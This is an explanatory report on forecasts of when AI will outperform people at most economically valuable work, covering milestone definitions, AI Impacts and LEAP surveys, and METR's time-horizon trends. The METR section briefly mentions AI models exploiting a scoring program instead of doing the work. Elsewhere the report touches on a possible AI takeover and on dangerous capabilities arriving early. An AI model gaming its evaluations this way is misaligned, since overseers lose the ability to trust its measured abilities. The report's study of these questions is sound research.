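# When AI may outperform people at most economically valuable work, and whether safeguards will be ready

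## What is being forecast, and why the date matters for safety

Forecasts of when AI systems will do most of the work that earns people a living, and do it better and more cheaply than people can, are called timelines. A good timeline gives probabilities over many years rather than a single date. The date matters for safety because safeguards (the technical methods, company practices, standards and laws meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) take time to build. They may not be ready when the systems arrive, as the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple warned in January 2026.

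OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised a version of this worry in its 2018 charter, which warns of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The time available depends on when human-level AI arrives, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. If they are right, institutions would have to prepare much faster and might still not be ready in time, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

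Forecasters use at least seven milestones for "better than people at economically valuable work", and the dates they give for them can be decades apart.

### The milestones

The best-known definition comes from the same charter, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to check. Sarma and colleagues point out that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It could mean more than half of all tasks, of all hours or of all wages, and each would set a different threshold. The definition also sets no limit on how much the systems can cost.

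AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task, and do it both better and at a lower cost than people. The second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when the same holds for every occupation. In both cases, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

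A forecast date is of little use without its definition. In the December 2024 survey round, respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2042 and FAOL an even chance only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The gap is surprising because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and do not know what causes it. Respondents may picture physical labor when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. The FAOL question also follows questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through real jobs may lead respondents to give later dates.

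The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists who made unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI, which is much stricter than OpenAI's. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The system is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so people who get better at their jobs with AI's help do not raise the standard. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does.

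The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids the term AGI. Two of its milestones concern work inside AI companies. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The difference between the two is "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results.

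The group's third, broader milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the working test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, since there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies.

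| Milestone | Work it covers | Does physical work count? | Standard to beat | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | "Most" economically valuable work | Not stated | Humans | None |
| HLMI | Every task | Yes | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Yes | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the cost of human labor |
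| AC | Coding at a leading AI company | No | The company's human engineers | 5% of the company's computing power |
| SAR | AI research | No | The best human researchers, working without AI | 1% of the company's computing power, plus the coder's 5% |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Top human experts | The resources of a large technology company |

AC and SAR affect only a small number of jobs, but forecasters care about them because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI that does AI research can produce better AI, which then does the research better. If that loop is strong, TED-AI could follow SAR within months. If a shortage of computing power for experiments slows it, the gap could be much longer. The AI Futures Project's simulations include both outcomes.

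### One job, several dates

An accountant might keep a client's books, prepare tax returns, give advice, and drive to a warehouse four times a year to count stock for an audit. An AI system that does the books and tax returns better than she does covers most of her working hours. On a loose reading of OpenAI's charter, that is enough to meet the charter's standard, at least for her job.

LEAP's definition takes longer to satisfy. The system has to outperform an accountant who is better than nine in ten of her colleagues, and do so on 90% of the desk work, which probably includes dealing with clients who have lost half their receipts. It can cost several times her pay, and it doesn't have to do physical work such as counting stock in a warehouse. HLMI includes that physical work, so it also requires a machine that can count stock, and the whole service has to cost less than her wage. A system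 that did all her work very well at three times her salary would therefore pass LEAP's cost test but fail the one for HLMI. TED-AI raises the standard to the best accountants in the profession, though again only for desk work. The Automated Coder could arrive without changing an accountant's work at all.

Some clients will always prefer a human accountant. That preference does not delay HLMI or FAOL, because the definitions set such advantages aside.

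HLMI, FAOL and LEAP's version of AGI all require machines to succeed in every occupation each definition covers, so the date depends on the job that is hardest to automate. Much of nursing, unlike accounting, consists of turning patients, placing drips and noticing things at the bedside. LEAP's definition plausibly excludes the whole occupation, while HLMI and FAOL require machines to do it for less than a nurse's wage. Someone who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics could therefore consistently forecast an early date for LEAP's AGI and a very late one for FAOL.

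### Being able to do the work, and doing it

All seven milestones concern what AI systems can do. LEAP's definition adds that customers must be able to buy the system, but none of the seven requires that anyone actually use it. The accountant might keep her job for years after an AI system could do it, perhaps because the law requires a qualified person to sign the audit, or because her firm has not connected the system to its clients' files.

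The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this lag the diffusion gap. He measures it from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs to the time when AI does half of them, and he gives roughly even odds that it will be shorter than ten years. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first installations by two to four decades. They add that AI might be adopted faster because software spreads over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system could help with its own introduction.

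A forecast may refer to any of three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products and workflows include it; or when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when its effects will appear. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labor until 2045 may both be right.

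For safety, the date when AI gains a capability usually matters more than the date when it is widely adopted. A system that can find ways into computer networks or help design a pathogen is dangerous before most firms have bought it. Sarma and colleagues therefore argue that safety and security measures should be based on what systems can do, while policy on jobs and education can wait until economic effects appear. They add that dangerous abilities may come before AGI, however it is defined. Some safeguards may therefore have to be ready before the forecast date for AGI.

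Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes that some people use "timelines" to mean the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. That point might come before a visible takeover by AI, or never. The choice of endpoint has practical consequences. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in policy exercises in 2024 recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

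### How to read a forecast

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. It is not a prediction that the milestone will arrive that year. They think there is a 10% chance that it will arrive by their 10th percentile date, and a 90% chance by their 90th percentile date.

Forecasts of these dates are rarely symmetrical around the median, because the event can't come earlier than the present, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the median for the full automation of coding in mid-2032, with the 10th percentile five years earlier, in mid-2027, and the 90th more than fifty years later, in 2085. He has since moved to much earlier dates. The early tail may matter more than the median to someone preparing safeguards, since a one-in-ten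 chance of having eighteen months or less is a reason to start now.

Because of the same lopsidedness, the most likely year can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and 8% to 2031, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the decades after that. The most likely year is 2028, but the median falls at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project built its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, around the year it thought most likely for the automation of coding, but many readers took that year as the group's central estimate. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo later explained that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

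Survey medians also need careful reading. Grace and colleagues ask each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set, and average the curves. The headline year is where the average curve crosses 50%, even if hardly any individual curves cross 50% near that year. The average curve's width reflects how unsure respondents are and how much they disagree. It is not a margin of error, so a larger sample would not necessarily narrow it.

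Some of these forecasts are also conditional. LEAP's experts first estimated the probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, then the year it will arrive if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050, which makes the chance of AGI by 2050 roughly 40% rather than 50% (roughly, because medians from a panel do not multiply exactly). Quoting 2050 alone makes the forecast sound sooner than it is. The HLMI question has a different condition, that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has no such condition, which may account for a little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

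The assumption that matters most for safety is that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. The group had not been clear about this before, and some of its members had been assuming something different from what its published notes implied. The forecasts it made in November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, make the same assumption. Such a date estimates how much time remains if nobody acts to gain more. A pause in AI development would not prove it wrong, and two people who agree on the date can still expect quite different things to happen if one of them thinks a pause is likely.

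There are several kinds of evidence about these dates. Surveys and forecasting panels collect people's judgments. Tests of AI on long tasks and paid work measure what systems can already do, and mathematical models use trends in the results to estimate dates. Observations inside AI companies help show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and economic data help show how quickly employers are adopting it.

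## What researchers and forecasting panels expect

AI researchers now expect machines to outperform people at every task much sooner than they did ten years ago. When AI Impacts first surveyed them in 2016, their combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years away. In December 2024 the even-chance date was 2042, 18 years away. LEAP, whose panel also includes economists, policy researchers and professional-grade forecasters, gives a later date for a milestone that looks easier to reach.

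### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace led the AI Impacts survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions to avoid attracting mainly people with strong feelings about AI to its survey. The invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. AI Impacts also offers about $50 and sends many reminders to encourage people with no particular interest in the subject to take part. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part. Portfolio reports that 19,874 invitations in the 2024 round brought in 2,052 responses, or about 10%. The team then removed people it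 had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

Response rates like these are normal for a survey of this size, but they would distort the results if non-respondents held different views. To check for this, AI Impacts looked up demographic details of non-respondents in 2023. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, though only about a tenth of those invited were women. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and they expect HLMI sooner than others do. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

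Half of the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and (for HLMI) 40 years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves year by year. If three respondents' curves are at 90%, 40% and 5% in 2040, the combined forecast for that year is 45%.

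Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few respondents enter enormous numbers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from 2023. The median answer for how long it would take until full automation of labor (FAOL) had an even chance was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

The table below gives the results of all four rounds, with respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2059 date in the second row is the one Grace (2022) originally published; the team's later paper gives it as 2060.

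| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of FAOL | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Eight years passed between the first round and the last, so the wait would have shrunk from 45 years to 37 even if researchers had kept predicting 2061. The remaining 19 years of the fall come from a change in opinion, nearly all of it after 2022. The largest drop came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The survey also grew from two venues to six in that time, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain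 the drop.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and building a website that processes payments. The dates for these tasks moved earlier by one year on average, compared with about thirteen years for HLMI. Some of this difference is to be expected, because respondents thought most of the tasks would be feasible within ten years, so those dates had less room to move earlier.

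Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the recent rounds, even though the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of 296 conference researchers conducted in 2019, found earlier dates than the 2016 survey for many tasks. For example, respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. People's dates for HLMI probably reflect their general impression of AI progress at least as much as any tally of what AI still can't do.

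The date by which respondents see a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has also moved. In the 2023 survey it was 2027, four years away.

Survey respondents generally did not expect a sudden leap once HLMI arrived. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. If these estimates are right, there would probably be some time to respond even after machines could do every task, but the 10% chance of having less than two years is still a concern.

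Researchers have become more worried as their forecast dates have moved closer. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. About 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Respondents were split on the speed of development, with 34% most optimistic about the next five years if AI progressed faster, 34% if it progressed more slowly, and 29% if it continued at its current pace.

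### Why the wording changes the date

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that some participants answered the question about HLMI and others answered the one about FAOL. The researchers therefore didn't contradict themselves in the 2024 round, even though the HLMI and FAOL dates are 56 years apart. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

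AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views. The gap must therefore come from the questions, and it has several possible explanations.

Only the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted, but a rough calculation suggests that this condition can't explain much of the gap. Among people who answered in probabilities in 2023, the average estimate was a 55% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 25% chance of FAOL within 50 years. If the two milestones were the same event and the condition explained the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption at 55% or more and believe that any such disruption would hold automation back for the full 50 years, and few people are that pessimistic about science.

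Respondents in 2023 expected truck drivers to be automated much earlier than AI researchers, who work at a desk. These answers also fit poorly with the idea that the word "occupation" makes people picture physical work.

The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Respondents in the FAOL group first forecast dates for four particular jobs, then think of a job that will be among the last to be automated and forecast a date for that too. By the time they forecast FAOL, they have a hard case in mind, and FAOL can't come before it. People in the HLMI group get no such prompt, and they can easily read "every task" without picturing the hardest ones. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the FAOL group the FAOL question first.

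In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This suggests that the HLMI date better reflects what researchers believe, but the evidence is weak because it concerns single areas of AI research and assumes a constant rate of progress.

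Even the form of the answer makes a large difference to forecasts. In 2023, people who named years for HLMI put the 50% chance 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Forecasts for single jobs differ in the same way. Adamczewski notes that respondents who gave probabilities put the median chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043 at 50%, but about 85% of those who named years put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

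Changing the answer format moves the forecast date by 17 years, nearly as much as it moved between 2016 and 2024, which is a good reason to distrust any particular year. The trend is more reliable because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical and uses both formats in every round, so any bias from the wording should be roughly the same each time.

### Reanalyzing the 2023 answers

Adamczewski also examined how much the published dates depend on the way AI Impacts processes the answers. He first checked the gamma distributions fitted to each respondent's three answers. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match all three answers, and some of the fits are very poor. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the chance under the fitted curve was 99.98%.

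Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones did not add up to a large error.

His other changes had a larger effect. He took the median of respondents' probabilities, whereas AI Impacts takes the mean. He also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because, in his view, the two questions differ only in wording.

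| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for an even chance of FAOL, where the published paper has 2116.)

The mean and the median differ because researchers disagree so much. For the early years, most give a low probability and a few give a high one, which raises the mean but not the median. For later years, most are nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived, but a minority of skeptics lowers the mean. The median therefore starts lower and finishes higher than the mean, which makes the group look more confident than it is. This is how the merged forecast can reach 80% seven years before the forecast for HLMI alone, despite including all the pessimistic answers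 about occupations.

Whether to merge the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is debatable. One argument for merging them is that people will quote a single number whatever AI Impacts publishes, and they tend to choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Grace herself had written that the headline figure for 2022 left out the FAOL answers "biasedly". AI Impacts also already merges answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities, even though these differ by a factor of two.

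The merged date of 2073 is a compromise between two question wordings, and few respondents may actually expect it. If the order of the questions pushes the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) back, half of the merged forecast is skewed later too. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near the extremes, with one large group of respondents thinking full automation by then is almost impossible and another thinking it is almost certain.

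Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, moderate confidence in merging the questions, and very high confidence that any summary should show how widely the experts disagree. On the merged data, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. He would rather people quoted a range, from 2048 to 2103, than any single year.

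### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP differs from the AI Impacts surveys in who takes part and how often they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute selects the panel and asks it new questions every month. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public many of the same questions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments first identified superforecasters, contributed to the launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, partly funded it.

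The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see whether individuals change their minds. In the AI Impacts surveys, a change between rounds could in principle come from different people responding.

In the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it arrives by then. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, those chances are roughly 20% and 60%. Their overall chance would pass 50% around the late 2050s.

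These dates are surprisingly late next to the AI Impacts results. LEAP's AGI has to meet a higher standard of performance, but it leaves out physical work and has a looser limit on cost, so most people would expect it before HLMI. Yet LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050 on the earliest reading, while the conference authors put HLMI at 2042, even though they answered sixteen months earlier, when AI could do less.

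The people on the panel may be more cautious. Economists and policy researchers have less reason than machine-learning researchers to think that AI will keep improving quickly. But the wording could also be responsible. LEAP's definition refers to "every primarily non-physical occupation", and in the AI Impacts surveys, questions about occupations produce much later dates than questions about tasks. If the word "occupation" has the same effect on LEAP's panelists, some of the difference between the two groups comes from the wording rather than from differing opinions.

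The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up gives the 90th-percentile definition of AGI, but a footnote describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's definition sets a higher standard on each task but doesn't require success in every occupation. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date should probably say which definition they mean.

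#### How the question is settled

LEAP lets a majority of its panelists decide whether AGI exists, because no test can establish it. This avoids having to write a perfect test decades ahead, but it means panelists have to forecast each other's opinions. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, but that experts will argue about it for another five years, should answer 2040. The panel will also have changed a good deal by 2050, and nobody can know how its future members will interpret the definition.

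Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misreport, and the institute misreported one in its first release. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that each best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute presented in its launch report as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen.

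The two claims are different, and experts with very different views could both answer 23%. One might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect the result to be ambiguous enough that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel agrees it was rapid. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a blogger who writes as titotal, raised the problem, and the institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

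The AGI question doesn't have this defect. The 80% is a real probability, though it is the probability that a majority will vote in agreement.

#### Rising expectations of AI's impact

LEAP asked its panelists in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how important AI will be by 2040. They answer on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which runs up to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

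In 2026, experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. That total includes a 35% chance that AI reaches level 8 on a scale of impact, the level comparable to electricity, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had started out more doubtful, but the gap between the two groups narrowed by about half. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

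These shifts are modest. After nine months of rapid progress in AI, the panel as a whole expected AI to matter somewhat more than it had before, but not everyone moved in the same direction. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

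The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent the people who build the most advanced AI systems. The survey team finds respondents through published papers, and the leading companies have been publishing less. Portfolio reports that the team acknowledges this problem in the 2024 round.

People who work at AI companies seem to expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with those of American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about theirs.

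It is hard to know how much weight to give the staff. They work with the newest systems every day and may see what others can't. But many presumably joined an AI company because they already expected AI to be important, and their own work includes a lot of coding, which AI does unusually well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar division in interviews with 25 leading researchers, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

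Selection can also work in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to respond, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much, because only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. HLMI also covers every kind of human work, so nurses and electricians know things about the question that machine-learning researchers don't, but none of these surveys includes them as experts.

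Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at predicting its progress, which is partly why LEAP includes superforecasters. But general forecasting skill may not settle when human-level AI will arrive either, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected it by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting the year's results.

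AI Impacts regards the dates as rough estimates that nobody should rely on too heavily. It defends collecting them because they disprove the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. It also argues that governments have to bet on some view of the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well know what informed people think.

The surveys are good evidence that informed forecasts span many decades and have been moving earlier. A government could reasonably prepare for human-level AI in the 2030s without assuming that it will come then. The surveys can't show whether 2042 is a better guess than 2035 or 2060, because no one has a track record of forecasting anything comparable, and surveying more people wouldn't provide one.

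These forecasts also go out of date quickly. When LEAP's spring 2026 wave opened, the best AI models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR, an organization that tests AI models, published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

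More recent polls tend to be small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results of a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Yet 52% also said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of them must expect that breakthrough soon. With so few respondents, the poll is at most weak evidence that opinion has moved again since the larger surveys.

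The 2042 date comes from answers that AI Impacts collected from researchers in December 2024 and published in September 2026. When they answered, the researchers had not seen any of the AI models released in 2025 or 2026.

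## Trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete

Survey forecasts rest on people's impressions of AI progress. Tests of AI systems measure progress more directly, but most are hard to use for forecasting. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, AI models soon get nearly everything right on a given test, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two can't be compared, so there is no long trend to extend.

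METR avoids this problem by measuring every task by the time it takes a skilled person. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would.

### How METR measures a time horizon

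METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If nobody has finished a task, someone at METR estimates its length.

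A long task has to be a single piece of connected work, such as debugging a complicated program in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour math problems would still count as one-hour tasks.

Each AI model then attempts every task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR staff review suspicious passes in case the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

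Next, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. METR (2026) gives the formula in an analysis of its own modeling choices, and it simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

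Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. Those horizons give a β of about 0.83. The curve then predicts a success rate of about 91% on one-hour tasks and 32% on 40-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

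Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### What the measurements show

METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. It found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

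The table below shows 50% horizons for some well-known models. All but the last come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more |

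The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which works out at one doubling every 4.7 months.

METR (2026) found a similar speed-up when it introduced version 1.1 of its tests in January. The new version has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the 196-day rate.

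Changing the tasks caused some of this speed-up. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short.

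In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At 80% success, its horizon was about three hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the tests had too few tasks that long.

For its newest results, published in November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so a "working week" is much less exact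 than the four minutes for GPT-4.

Other groups have found exponential growth too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows that a single exponential curve fits results from June 2023 to February 2026 on another machine-learning benchmark, although the analysis relies on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

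### Extending the trend

If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it has to double 3.4 times to reach a work-month (about 167 hours) and seven times to reach a work-year (about 2,000 hours). The table shows when it would reach each length with a doubling time of 105 days, which is close to METR's latest estimate, and with the older figure of seven months. It also shows the dates for 80% success, starting from a horizon of three hours.

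| Horizon | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Work-year, 50% success | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| Work-month, 80% success | November 2027 | August 2029 |
| Work-year, 80% success | November 2028 | September 2031 |

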